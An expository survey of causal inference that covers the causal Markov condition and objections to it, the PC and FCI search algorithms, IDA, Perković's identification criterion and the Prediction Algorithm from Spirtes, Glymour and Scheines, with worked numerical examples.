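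The graph also encodes an assumption about mechanisms. A system is modular if someone can change how one variable gets its value without changing how the others get theirs. Many writers hold that every causal system is modular. In *Modularity*, Cartwright counts Pearl and the economist Kevin Hoover among them, but argues that there can be causation without modularity. The Manipulation Theorem requires only that the policy under consideration acts on its target and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. This may be true even in a system that isn't modular, where some of those other mechanisms cannot be changed one at a time.

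### The case for the condition

The mathematical result concerns systems that look random only because some causes are hidden. For example, suppose a circuit's output wire carries current only when both input wires do. The first input is on half the time and the second, independently, 40% of the time. An observer who cannot see the second input will find that the output is on in 40% of the cases where the first input is on, and never when it is off. The output seems to depend partly on chance, although the two inputs fully determine it.

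Spirtes and colleagues prove that the Markov condition holds in every population of such systems if the systems all have the same structure and their outside causes are independent of one another. Once we fix a variable's direct causes, only its own hidden causes can make it vary. These are independent of other variables' hidden causes, so the remaining variation is independent of everything except the variable's own effects. Glymour (1999) added in *Rabbit Hunting* that the book should have restricted this defence to systems without feedback.

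The proof relies heavily on the outside causes being independent. Spirtes and colleagues describe this independence as partly a substantive assumption and partly a convention, because when they find that a system's inputs are correlated, they conclude that the graph has left out a cause. The proof therefore shows that if the inputs have no unexplained correlations, none will appear downstream, but it cannot show that inputs are never correlated without a cause.

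Causation, Prediction, and Search appeals to experience to support the causal Markov condition. Electrical, mechanical and chemical devices satisfy it, and people rely on it whenever they trace a fault. Glymour challenges sceptics to use household chemicals or batteries and bulbs to build a system without feedback that violates the condition even when every cause is taken into account. Experiments also depend on the condition. If patients assigned to a drug by a coin flip recover more often than the rest, investigators conclude that the drug helped. They could not conclude this if coin flips and recoveries might be correlated without any causal connection.

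One could adopt a weaker principle, that a variable's direct causes "screen off" only its more remote causes, meaning that they make the variable independent of those causes. Spirtes and colleagues point out that, oddly, X and Y would then have to be independent given Y's direct causes if X had the slightest indirect influence on Y, but could be dependent given those causes if X had no influence on Y at all.

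According to *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, to make a convincing case against the condition, a critic would have to produce a large-scale system that violates it and give a strong reason to think that the natural and social systems we want to explain violate it as well. In the book's view, nobody had done this as of 1993.

### The quantum exception

*Causation, Prediction, and Search* accepts that the causal Markov condition appears to be violated on a small scale. Some quantum events produce pairs of particles whose spins, measured along the same direction, are always opposite. Half the time the left particle is "up" and the right one "down", and half the time the reverse. If the two results were independent given the state in which the pair was produced, "left up, right down" would have a probability of ½ × ½, or one quarter, but its actual probability is one half.

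An obvious explanation is that each pair has a hidden feature that settles both results in advance. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that if this is true and nothing done at one detector can instantly affect the other, the correlations between measurements along different directions cannot exceed a certain limit. Experiments have found correlations above that limit. Spirtes and colleagues conclude that the Markov condition appears to be false here unless one allows instantaneous influences. They don't think this is a reason to give up the condition elsewhere, and point out that people still use classical physics to compute orbits although it is strictly false.

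The comparison is only partly reassuring. Physicists can use a better theory to calculate the error in a classically predicted orbit. Epidemiologists have no such theory for the errors that come from assuming the Markov condition, so they have to rely on how well the assumption has worked for large-scale systems.

Whether the quantum case is a real violation also depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the particles' exact positions and the wave function together determine the results, so a complete description of the cause screens the results off from each other, but the theory allows influences at a distance. In theories where measurement collapses the quantum state at random, the description is already complete, and the correlation remains.

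### Cartwright's factory

Cartwright's best-known counterexample concerns a city that buys a chemical for its sewage plant. One supplier, Cheap-but-Dirty, uses a genuinely probabilistic process that yields the chemical on 80% of the days it operates. Whenever the process yields the chemical, it also emits a pollutant. The factory is a common cause of the two products, and neither product causes the other. Yet knowing that the factory operated does not make them independent:

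| On a day when Cheap-but-Dirty operates | If the factory screened them off | In Cartwright's example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and pollutant | 64% | 80% |
| Chemical only | 16% | 0% |
| Pollutant only | 16% | 0% |
| Neither | 4% | 20% |

The company uses the Markov condition in its defence. It argues that if the factory caused both products, they would be independent on the days the factory operates. They are not, so the company concludes that the pollution must come from using the chemical in the sewage plant.

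A city that believed the chemical causes the pollution would expect to stop the pollution by destroying the chemical on delivery. In fact, the pollution would continue on 80% of the days the factory operates. The city's other predictions would be unaffected, since both accounts imply that hiring Cheap-but-Dirty brings pollution on 80% of its days.

Glymour replies that the company's story is incoherent. The rival supplier's chemical does not pollute, so using the chemical cannot be the whole explanation. That is correct, but the company could say that only its own version pollutes, and that would fit all the data.

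His other reply is that the factory does not exist. He argues that imagining an exception cannot refute a claim about nature, just as imagining an object that accelerates past the speed of light cannot refute special relativity. He compares the Markov condition to the generalisation that rabbits don't have opposable thumbs. An exception is conceivable, but trying to catch rabbits by the thumb would be a very bad strategy. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the example alone refutes the condition. It also means the condition is an empirical generalisation, which could prove less reliable in some fields than in others.

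A more direct reply is to describe the cause in finer detail. Spirtes and colleagues had already answered two similar examples this way. In one, a television has an unreliable switch, and even when the switch is on, a picture is more likely if there is sound. The missing variable is whether the circuit has closed. In the other, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a cue ball may send two other balls into their pockets. The two results are not independent given only that a collision happened, but they are independent given the cue ball's exact momentum at impact. In the factory, the missing variable could be whether the reaction takes place on a given day. Both products appear if it does and neither appears if it doesn't, so once we know whether it took place, finding the pollutant gives us no more information about the chemical.

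This reply works even if the reaction happens by irreducible chance, as long as the chance operates before the paths to the two effects divide. It fails only if a single chance event produces both effects with no intermediate stage, as when an unstable particle decays into two fragments with opposite momenta. Cartwright can stipulate that her factory works like that, but she would need evidence that real factories, or people, do. Spirtes and colleagues have no proof for such cases either, and say that they assume the condition for systems with irreducible chance.

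In *Interactive Causes*, Schurz (2017) accepts decay as a counterexample to the Markov condition and revises the theory to accommodate it. He separates the condition into three independent principles, and decay violates only the one that says common causes screen off their effects from each other. He also shows that some models with common causes that violate this principle have no faithful equivalent without them, so a finer description is not always available. Papineau (2025) likewise replaces the Markov condition, but with Reichenbach's principle, whose central idea is that correlated quantities are either cause and effect or effects of a common cause. Cartwright's factory fits that idea because its two products have a common cause. But a forecaster who multiplies separate factors for the chemical and the pollutant also needs the common cause to screen them off from each other.

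If screening off fails, the forecaster can use a single factor for both products, P(chemical, pollutant | factory). This correctly predicts the effect of changing supplier, but not the effect of the city interfering with the chemical, because that depends on how the city does it. Destroying the chemical on delivery leaves the pollution at 80%, whereas stopping the reaction ends it. If stopping the reaction were the only way to prevent the chemical, the system would not be modular, and a graph with separate arrows to the two products would give the wrong prediction.

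### Hausman and Woodward's argument from manipulation

The philosophers Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, tried to give the condition a deeper foundation by arguing that it is implicit in the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, so nobody can reject one and keep the other. They used modularity to link the two.

For example, low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and storms. Among days with the same air pressure, the reading still varies slightly because the needle sticks or someone taps the glass. These disturbances affect only the barometer, so each one amounts to a small intervention on the reading. Because the reading doesn't cause storms, intervening on it doesn't change the chance of one. The reading and the storm are therefore independent on days with the same pressure, as the Markov condition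 requires.

The argument works for the barometer because the disturbances are outside causes unrelated to the weather. Cartwright's factory has no such disturbances. On the days when it operates, the chemical varies by pure chance, and the same chance event produces the pollutant, so this variation does not resemble an intervention on the chemical alone. The argument therefore supports the condition in much the same systems as the book's proof does, those whose outside causes are independent.

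Cartwright (2009), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, a reply first published in 2002, rejected all three parts of the position. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, added that the proof needs a rule about what counts as a successful test for causation, and does not start from the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Under the rule, if changing barometer readings in the right way changes the storms, then the readings cause the storms. The manipulation idea is the converse, that if the readings caused storms, we could change the storms by changing the readings. One could accept the rule without accepting this idea.

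She also argued that such tests do not require the Markov condition, and her factory example supports this. If the city switches suppliers at random, pollution appears only when it uses Cheap-but-Dirty, whereas destroying the chemical leaves the pollution in place. The city can learn the correct causal structure from these two experiments even though the Markov condition fails.

Her remaining objection was that the proof is invalid. Steel (2006) agreed in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, and argued that even the intended conclusion is weaker than the Markov condition. The barometer argument concerns only pairs of variables, for instance, while the Markov condition also covers sets of variables. If two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, that variable is independent of each coin but determined by the two together. A graph with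 no arrows between the three variables is consistent with the independence of every pair but still violates the Markov condition. Steel thought Hausman and Woodward could repair the argument but doubted that the repaired version would lend the condition much support.

In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledged that Cartwright had exposed gaps, reconstructed their central argument, and questioned her claim that the causal Markov condition typically fails. In a companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they argued that violations of the condition would upset two expectations that come with thinking of causes as means of manipulation. We don't expect variables to be correlated spontaneously, and we expect the dependence between variables without interventions to be related to their dependence under interventions. Cartwright's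 factory upsets the second, because its two products always occur together until someone destroys the chemical.

This is a good reason to look for a missing variable, such as the reaction, whenever a correlation persists after we have accounted for the known common causes, but it does not prove that one exists. In the quantum case, Hausman and Woodward suggested that the two measurement results might be a single event, since nobody can intervene on one without acting on the other. That may be true at the instant of collapse, but afterwards anyone can move the pointer on one detector without affecting the other. Alternatively, they suggested that some non-causal relation connects the results, but they did not specify which one.

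### Violations in ordinary data

In most research, the way investigators collect and record their data is a much bigger worry than irreducible chance. The causal process may satisfy the Markov condition even when the variables in the data set do not.

Mixing different populations can cause this. In 1903 Yule gave the example of a trait that half of all fathers and sons have, but only 10% of mothers and daughters. It is not inherited in either line. In a sample with equal numbers of father–son and mother–daughter pairs, 30% of the offspring have the trait, but the figure rises to 43% among those whose parent has it. Sex is a common cause missing from the pooled data. Within each sex, whether the offspring has the trait is independent of whether the parent does. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with patients who have Broca's aphasia, a speech disorder. If these patients' scores on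 two tests are correlated, the two skills may depend on one damaged capacity, or the group may contain people with different kinds of brain damage.

Spirtes and colleagues prove that in linear models, the strength of each effect can vary from person to person without creating new correlations of this kind, as long as it varies independently of everything else.

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the example of bread prices in England and the sea level in Venice. Both have risen over the years, so they are correlated, and any common causes they have do not explain all of the correlation. Spirtes and colleagues treat the record as a mixture of populations, one for each moment. This preserves the condition, but only by making time a common cause, and no policy can manipulate time. Analysts often study changes between periods instead of levels, and Glymour lists this among the adjustments that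 users of the book's software have to make.

How a sample is selected can also create a correlation. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people, and a study recruits anyone who has at least one of them. Every participant without the first disease must have the second, but only 10% of those with the first do. An investigator who ignored the recruitment rule might conclude that the first disease protects against the second, and that curing the first would raise the risk of the second.

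The theory also assumes that one unit's values do not depend on another's unless the graph represents the connection. Deaths in small cars depend partly on how many large cars are on the road, so today's death rate in small cars may not hold after a law makes every car smaller.

Finally, a variable may be measured too coarsely. Suppose half of all smokers are heavy smokers, of whom 80% have yellow fingers and 20% develop lung cancer. Among light smokers, the figures are 20% and 5%. At each level of smoking, yellow fingers and cancer are independent. Among all smokers, however, 17% of those with yellow fingers develop cancer, compared with 8% of the others. If a survey records only whether people smoke, controlling for smoking will not remove this association, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that bleaching people's fingers would protect them from cancer.

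Coarse variables can also make the prediction wrong for a policy that acts only on smoking. The cancer rate among all smokers in this example is 12.5%. If a tax turned every heavy smoker into a light smoker, the survey would show as many smokers as before, so a forecaster using the yes-or-no variable would predict no change in cancer. But the rate among smokers would fall to 5%, even though each cigarette would still affect the lungs in the same way.

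## Predicting from a learned graph when no common cause is unmeasured

The forecasts for the smoking ban and the cigarette tax started from a known causal graph. More often, the investigator has to learn it from the data. This is easier under causal sufficiency, which means that no common cause is missing from the data. For this case, Spirtes and colleagues developed search algorithms that find every graph consistent with the independencies in the data.

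### The PC algorithm

The best-known search method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose a survey records smoking, asbestos exposure, lung damage and coughing. In fact, smoking and asbestos each damage the lungs, and the damage causes coughing, but the algorithm receives only the data. It proceeds as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge. Four variables give six edges.
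2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent. Smoking and asbestos are independent, so five edges remain.
3. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent given one neighbour. Given lung damage, coughing is independent of smoking and also of asbestos. That leaves three edges, all of them at lung damage.
4. Repeat with two neighbours held fixed, then three, until no variable has enough neighbours to continue. In this example no more edges disappear.
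5. Find the colliders. Smoking and asbestos share a neighbour, lung damage, but have no edge between them. They were independent without holding lung damage fixed, so lung damage must be a collider: smoking → lung damage ← asbestos.
6. Direct any edge whose direction now follows. An arrow from coughing to lung damage would make lung damage a collider between smoking and coughing, but those two are independent given lung damage. The arrow must therefore run from lung damage to coughing. The algorithm also directs an edge whenever the opposite direction would complete a cycle.

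Every edge now has an arrow, and the graph is correct.

The deletions rely on faithfulness. If it holds, two variables have an edge between them in the true graph exactly when no set of other variables makes them independent. SGS, an earlier algorithm by the same authors, checked every possible set. With 100 variables, that would take 2^98 tests for each true edge. The PC algorithm conditions only on current neighbours and tries small sets first, so it finishes quickly if each variable has few neighbours. It also avoids tests that hold many variables fixed, which require enormous samples. With 37 variables of three values each, testing whether two are independent given the rest would involve 3^35 combinations of values, or about 50 quadrillion. Spirtes and colleagues reported in 1993 that they could recover sparse graphs with up to a hundred variables.

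Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that the algorithm gives the right answer if the variables are causally sufficient, every unit in the population has the same causal relations, faithfulness holds, and every independence test is correct. They admitted that these conditions often fail in practice, for example when a small sample leads to a wrong test result. But they thought the conditions were no stronger than those needed to justify most of the causal models published in medicine and the social sciences.

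Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, points out that the same search can handle different kinds of data if the independence test is changed to suit them. Partial correlations suit Gaussian variables (those that jointly follow a normal distribution), contingency tables suit categorical variables, and kernel methods can detect nonlinear relationships. Other algorithms, such as greedy equivalence search, compare graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity.

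### Why the output is a pattern

If the survey had left out asbestos, the algorithm would have found only one independence, between smoking and coughing given lung damage. It would have kept the edges smoking – lung damage – coughing, but without a collider it could not have directed either of them. Three graphs entail exactly this independence:

- smoking → lung damage → coughing
- smoking ← lung damage → coughing
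- smoking ← lung damage ← coughing

The data rule out only the fourth possibility, in which both arrows point to lung damage.

Graphs that entail the same independencies form an equivalence class. Thomas Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they have edges between the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a variable with arrows coming from two others that have no edge between them. A pattern represents the class in one diagram, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every graph and an undirected edge where it differs. The graphs in the class can be recovered by directing the undirected edges in every way that creates neither a cycle nor a new unshielded collider.

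The 1993 algorithm sometimes left an edge undirected even though only one direction was possible. Meek published rules in 1995 that fill in the missing arrows. The result is a completed pattern, or CPDAG.

Spirtes and colleagues criticised LISREL and EQS, two statistical programs of the time, because the programs arbitrarily chose one of several equally good models and reported only that one. A user shown smoking ← lung damage → coughing, for example, would conclude that a smoking ban could not protect anyone's lungs, and would not learn that another model fitted just as well.

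Equivalence classes are small on average if every acyclic graph is equally likely, but Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, proved that their expected size grows exponentially for sparse random graphs. The PC algorithm handles sparse graphs best, so a search can find the correct class and still leave a very large number of candidate graphs. Many of those candidates may still imply the same effect for the intervention of interest.

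### Predicting when every graph agrees

The book's rule is to apply the Manipulation Theorem to every graph the pattern represents and to make a prediction only if all the results agree.

One of the book's two examples has the pattern X – Y – Z, like smoking – lung damage – coughing. Suppose a policy changes smoking. If smoking causes lung damage, then

P_Man(damage) = sum over smoking of P_Unman(damage | smoking) × P_Man(smoking)

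In the other two graphs, smoking has no effects, so the policy does not change the distribution of lung damage. Because the graphs imply different results, the investigator cannot predict the policy's effect.

The other example has the pattern U – X → Y ← Z. To get this pattern, suppose that the survey covers stress, smoking, lung damage and asbestos, and that stress affects the lungs only by making people smoke. The algorithm finds the collider at lung damage as before, but it cannot direct the edge between stress and smoking. The pattern is therefore

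stress – smoking → lung damage ← asbestos

It represents two graphs, one in which stress causes smoking and one in which smoking causes stress. The formula above gives the distribution of lung damage in both, so we can predict the policy's effect on lung damage. Measuring asbestos made this prediction possible, even though asbestos has no connection with smoking. Without a second cause of lung damage, there would have been no collider to show that the arrow runs from smoking to lung damage.

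The full joint distribution is still unpredictable. The investigator can forecast the state of people's lungs after a smoking ban but not how stressed they will be, because the ban changes stress if smoking causes stress but not if stress causes smoking.

Agreement among the graphs in a class does not make their prediction reliable if the true graph is missing from the class. Spirtes and colleagues describe a battery connected to a light bulb through a switch. While the switch is open, the bulb is always off, so its state is independent of the battery's charge. A search using data collected with the switch open would find no edge between battery and bulb, and every graph in the resulting class would fail to predict what happens when someone closes the switch. The investigator therefore has to know that the intervention will not activate a connection that was inactive during data collection.

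### IDA and the set of possible effects

When the graphs disagree, one can report the effect that each implies. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, developed this idea into a method called IDA. They wanted to find out which genes affect how much riboflavin (vitamin B2) the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* produces. They had measurements of the activity of almost all its genes, but no experiments, and hoped to identify the genes most worth testing.

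IDA assumes that the variables are jointly Gaussian. Effects are then linear, so the effect of X on Y is a single number, the change in the average of Y when an intervention raises X by one unit. In a given graph, this number is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and the parents of X. If Y is a parent of X, the effect is zero.

The pattern X – Y – Z represents three graphs. If every variable is standardised to variance 1 and X and Y have a correlation of 0.6, the effect of X on Y depends on the graph. In X → Y → Z, X has no parents, so regressing Y on X alone gives an effect of 0.6. In X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z, Y is a parent of X, so the effect is 0. IDA therefore returns 0.6, 0, 0. For the pattern U – X → Y ← Z with the same correlation between X and Y, it returns 0.6, 0.6. The regression includes U only in the graph where U is a parent of X. Including U doesn't change the coefficient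 on X, because U is independent of Y given X.

The set can be informative even when its members differ. If the possible effects were 0.2 and 0.5, the investigator would know that X raises Y by at least 0.2. Maathuis and colleagues rank variables by the smallest absolute value in the set, which is a lower bound on the size of the effect. This ranking is cautious, because a gene with possible effects of 0.6, 0 and 0 ranks below one with 0.1 and 0.1, even though the first gene's effect may be six times as large. Two zeros out of three do not mean that the effect is probably zero, because each value comes from a possible graph and the data do not show that the graphs are equally likely.

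Ordinary multiple regression can rank variables very differently from the effects of intervening on them. In one of the paper's examples, each unit increase in X2 directly raises Y by 2, but it also raises X1 and X3 by 0.8 each, and each unit increase in X1 or X3 lowers Y by 1. A regression on all three variables gives coefficients of −1 for X1, 2 for X2 and −1 for X3, which makes X2 look the most important. But an intervention on X2 also changes X1 and X3, so its total effect is 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, the smallest of the three in magnitude.

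Listing every graph in the class becomes impractical with more than about ten variables. Maathuis and colleagues avoid listing them all because the calculation depends only on the parents of X. In their example, undirected edges connect X to A, X to B, and A to C, and no edge connects A to B. The three edges can be directed in eight ways, four of which are valid. X has no parents in one of these four graphs, only A as a parent in two, and only B in the other.

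The faster version of IDA checks possible sets of parents for X instead of listing the graphs. It considers each set of neighbours that could be the parents (nothing, A, B, or both) and rejects any that would create a new unshielded collider at X, which here eliminates only "both". This local check provably gives the same distinct effects as the full list, but it does not show how many graphs give each effect. For X – Y – Z it would return 0.6 and 0.

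*Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extended IDA to interventions on several variables at once. *Estimate Collapsibility of Causal Effects in Completed Partial DAGs* (2026) showed how to remove variables irrelevant to the effect before running IDA. In one example, this reduces the number of graphs from eight to three without losing any possible effects.

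### Narrowing the class

Investigators often know something about the causal order, and their most reliable knowledge is usually about time. If A happened before B, any edge between them must point from A to B. Spirtes and colleagues build this rule into the search and also let the user require or forbid particular edges. The algorithm then treats the user's beliefs as certain, even where the data suggest otherwise. They concede that this "may not always be judicious".

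One fact can settle several directions. In the pattern smoking – lung damage – coughing, suppose we know that people smoked before their lungs were damaged. The first arrow then runs from smoking to lung damage. The second must run from lung damage to coughing, since otherwise lung damage would be a collider, which the pattern rules out. We can then predict the effect of smoking on lung damage. If we knew instead that the damage came before the coughing, two graphs would remain, and the effect of smoking could still be either 0.6 or 0.

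An experiment can also eliminate graphs. With the pattern X – Y – Z, randomising Y is enough to find the correct one:

- If only Z responds, the graph is X → Y → Z.
- If only X responds, it is X ← Y ← Z.
- If both respond, it is X ← Y → Z.

In the first case, the investigator can predict that raising X by one unit will raise Y by 0.6, although nobody has manipulated X. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (Blondel, 2023) uses the same principle to choose cheap experiments. Before running an experiment, one calculates the result that each candidate graph predicts. The actual result will eliminate some of the candidates if these predictions differ, but none if they are all the same.

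*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows how many experiments it takes to learn a whole graph when there are no unmeasured common causes, feedback or selection bias. Randomising a variable can reveal its effects but not its causes. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log2(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough, counting observation of the system as one experiment.

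With 16 variables, the investigator needs, for each pair, an experiment that randomises exactly one of the two, to see whether the other responds. If the variables are numbered from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary, the first experiment can randomise the eight variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so four experiments cover every pair. But if the randomised variable did not influence the other, there may be no edge between them or an arrow in the opposite direction. A fifth experiment, which observes the system without randomising anything, shows which pairs have an edge. Randomising one variable at a time would take 15 experiments. If no experiment can randomise more than four variables, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives seven experiments.

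These figures are for the worst case, a graph with an edge between every pair of variables. Such a graph entails no independencies, so its pattern contains no arrows. Sparser graphs can need fewer experiments. The calculation also assumes that the investigator knows every independence in each experiment exactly, which in practice would require large samples.

Assumptions about the form of causal relationships can determine the direction of more edges without an experiment. Ni illustrates this with the linear system X → Y → W. If each variable's random noise is Gaussian, the data fit all three graphs in the pattern X – Y – W equally well. If the noise is not Gaussian, regression can distinguish the directions. Regressing Y on X leaves only Y's own noise, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, because both contain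 the noise of X and Y. The LiNGAM method uses this difference to find the whole graph. It works less well when the noise is close to Gaussian, because a limited sample then contains little information about direction.

Even with Gaussian noise, the causal direction can be found if all the noise terms are known to have the same variance. Suppose this variance is 1 and Y = 0.75X + noise. The correlation is still 0.6, but the variance of X is 1 and that of Y is about 1.56. The variable with the lowest variance must come first in the causal order. But the equal-variance assumption depends on the units of measurement, and standardising the variables, as in the IDA example, would remove the difference in variance that reveals the direction.

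### Perković's criterion

Perković (2019), in *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs*, gives a condition for deciding directly from the pattern whether an effect is predictable. The investigator does not need to list the graphs or identify the correct one. The condition also applies to an MPDAG, the diagram produced by adding background knowledge to the pattern and working out all the arrows that follow from it.

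A path from X to Y is possibly causal if no arrow between any two variables on it points back towards X. The effect of X on Y is predictable if and only if no possibly causal path from X to Y starts with an undirected edge. When a policy manipulates several variables, this condition applies only to paths that start at one manipulated variable and contain no others.

The condition is necessary because if such a path exists, X may affect Y along it in one graph of the class, while in another the path's first edge points to X. In the book's pattern X – Y – Z, the edge X – Y is such a path, so the effect of X on Y is not predictable. In U – X → Y ← Z, the only possibly causal path from X to Y starts with an arrow, so the effect of X on Y is predictable. The effect of X on U is not predictable, because the edge X – U is undirected.

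The condition is also sufficient, and Perković supplies a formula for the prediction. It generalises the Manipulation Theorem by treating variables connected by undirected edges as a group, with one factor for the whole group given its parents. For example, suppose we know that drinking and diet both affect smoking and cancer, but not whether drinking affects diet or the reverse. The cancer rate under a smoking ban is then

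sum over drinking and diet of P(cancer | no smoking, drinking, diet) × P(drinking, diet)

The joint distribution of drinking and diet is the same whichever way the arrow between them runs, so the missing direction does not matter.

Background knowledge can rule out a causal path even when the path's edges remain undirected. In one of Perković's examples, X and Y1 both cause Y2, and X – V – Y1 is a path of undirected edges. The investigator also knows that Y1 causes X, so X cannot cause Y1 through V, because that would create a cycle. The joint distribution of Y1 and Y2 after an intervention on X is therefore predictable, and equals P(y1) × P(y2 | x, y1). The effect on V is not predictable, because the edge between X and V could point either way.

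LaPlante and Perković (2025), in *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs*, extend this work to effects within subgroups. For example, a government might want to know whether free pre-kindergarten particularly benefits some group of children. For groups whose membership the treatment cannot affect, they give a formula similar to the one for the whole population. For other groups, they adapt Pearl's do-calculus to graphs with undirected edges and use it in a complete algorithm, meaning one that finds the effect whenever the graph and the observational data determine it.

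All these methods start from a single pattern, but an investigator unwilling to assume full faithfulness may be left with several patterns. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for an effect to be predictable across a set of equivalence classes. The proof covers sets of patterns but not yet MPDAGs in general.

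## Predicting from a learned graph when common causes may be unmeasured

Few investigators can be sure that they have measured every common cause. Data on smoking and lung cancer alone cannot rule out an unmeasured gene that causes both, but adding data on other variables sometimes can.

### FCI and partial ancestral graphs

The PC algorithm can draw a wrong arrow when a common cause is unmeasured. In the survey of smoking, asbestos, lung damage and coughing, it drew an arrow from smoking to lung damage. Suppose smoking were harmless, and poverty, which the survey did not record, led people both to smoke and to live in damp houses that damaged their lungs. The data would contain the same independencies, so PC would draw the same arrow.

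Spirtes and colleagues developed the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm to allow for unmeasured common causes. Colombo and Maathuis (2014) describe FCI as starting with PC's search for edges, then running more independence tests to account for the hidden variables. PC can condition only on neighbours because, when no common cause is hidden, any two variables without an edge between them are independent given the parents of one or the other. This rule can fail when common causes are hidden, so FCI also has to condition on sets that include more distant variables.

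FCI is more cautious about directions too. It starts with a circle at both ends of every edge, meaning "undetermined". It replaces a circle with an arrowhead or a tail only where every graph that fits the independencies agrees. The result is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. An edge in a PAG means that no set of measured variables makes the two variables independent, and its marks have these meanings:

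- A → B: A causes B, directly or through other variables.
- A ↔ B: neither causes the other, so they have a hidden common cause.
- A o→ B: B does not cause A. Either A causes B, or they have a hidden common cause, or both.
- A o–o B: the data leave both ends open.

For the lung survey, the PAG is smoking o→ lung damage ←o asbestos, with a plain arrow from lung damage to coughing. FCI cannot rule out the damp houses, so the effect of smoking on lung damage is no longer predictable, as it was under causal sufficiency. The effect of lung damage on coughing is still predictable. If a hidden variable caused both lung damage and coughing, lung damage would be a collider on the path from smoking to coughing through that variable, and conditioning on lung damage would make smoking and coughing dependent. In the data they are independent given lung damage, so there is no such hidden cause.

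The 1993 book used the partially oriented inducing path graph, an older relative of the PAG. The two kinds of graph differ when A causes B and the two variables also share a hidden common cause. The book's graph has arrowheads at both ends of the edge to record the hidden cause, while a PAG has A → B to record the causation. Zhang (2008), in *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, showed that a PAG has at least as many informative marks as the book's graph, and sometimes more. Unlike an arrow in a PAG, however, an arrow in the book's graph rules out a hidden common cause of the variables it connects.

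### The Prediction Algorithm

The Manipulation Theorem splits the distribution into one factor for each variable given its parents, which is impossible if some of the parents are missing from the data. Spirtes and colleagues therefore look for another way to split the distribution of the measured variables, in which every factor except the one for the manipulated variable is invariant in all the graphs that fit the data. If they find one, they do not need to know which graph is true.

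In the main example, a survey records smoking, lung cancer, genotype, income and whether people's parents smoked. There may also be hidden common causes. In Zhang's version, for instance, a person's unrecorded profession affects both income and smoking. FCI finds edges into smoking from income, parents' smoking and genotype, each with a circle at the end away from smoking. It also finds an edge between genotype and cancer, and an arrow from smoking to cancer.

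We can infer the arrow from smoking to cancer because income is unrelated to cancer among people with the same genotype and smoking habits. If cancer caused smoking, or something hidden caused both, smoking would be a collider on a path from income to cancer, and holding it fixed would make income and cancer dependent. So smoking causes cancer, and nothing hidden confounds the two once genotype is taken into account.

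The Prediction Algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set the answer to "unknown" and build the graph with FCI.
2. Put the variables in an order that fits the graph. Before smoking, place only the variables that smoking definitely does not cause and any that will influence smoking under the policy. Here the order can be income, parents' smoking, genotype, smoking, cancer.
3. For each variable, find the smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. This gives the product P(income) × P(parents) × P(genotype) × P(smoking | income, parents, genotype) × P(cancer | genotype, smoking).
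4. Check that every factor except the one for smoking is invariant when the policy manipulates smoking.
5. If they all are, put the new factor for smoking in place of the old one and return the result. If not, try another order. If every order fails, the answer remains "unknown".

Theorems 7.3 and 7.4 give the test for step 4, extending Theorem 7.1 from a known graph to a learned one. Suppose a policy manipulates X and the factor being tested is P(Y | Z).

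- If X is in Z, the factor is invariant provided that every path that might connect X to Y, given the rest of Z, starts with an arrow out of X (Theorem 7.3).
- If X is not in Z, the factor is invariant provided that no path might connect X to Y given Z, or that X cannot be a cause of Y or of anything in Z (Theorem 7.4).

In the example, P(genotype) is invariant because smoking cannot be a cause of genotype. P(cancer | genotype, smoking) is invariant because, with genotype fixed, the only path from smoking to cancer is the arrow itself. The factors for income and parents' smoking are invariant as well, but they drop out of a forecast of cancer under a ban that applies to everyone. With S for smoking, G for genotype and L for lung cancer, the prediction is

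P_new(L) = sum over G and S of P_new(S) × P(G) × P(L | G, S)

This is the same calculation as in the drinking example, except that the investigator started with the graph there, and here the algorithm inferred from the data that adjusting for genotype was enough.

The book also applies the algorithm to a survey of seven variables, from which two causes, genotype and environmental pollution, are missing. It predicts the whole joint distribution after a manipulation of smoking:

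P(income) × P(parents) × P(heart disease) × P_new(smoking) × P(cilia damage | smoking, heart disease) × P(lung capacity | cilia damage, heart disease, smoking) × P(breathing test | cilia damage, heart disease, lung capacity)

The first three factors are invariant because the graph rules out any directed path from smoking to those variables. The factors for cilia damage and lung capacity are invariant because every relevant path starts with an arrow out of smoking. The last factor is invariant because no path could connect smoking to the breathing test given the three variables it conditions on. The factors do not have to follow the causal structure, and a variable may appear in a factor only because it carries information about a hidden cause.

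Theorem 7.5 guarantees correct predictions if the unmanipulated distribution is faithful to the unmanipulated graph and the policy is a manipulation in the book's sense. It also assumes that the independence judgements are correct and that the policy creates no new dependencies. Spirtes and colleagues concluded that Mosteller and Tukey's pessimism may have been justified at the time but was not well founded.

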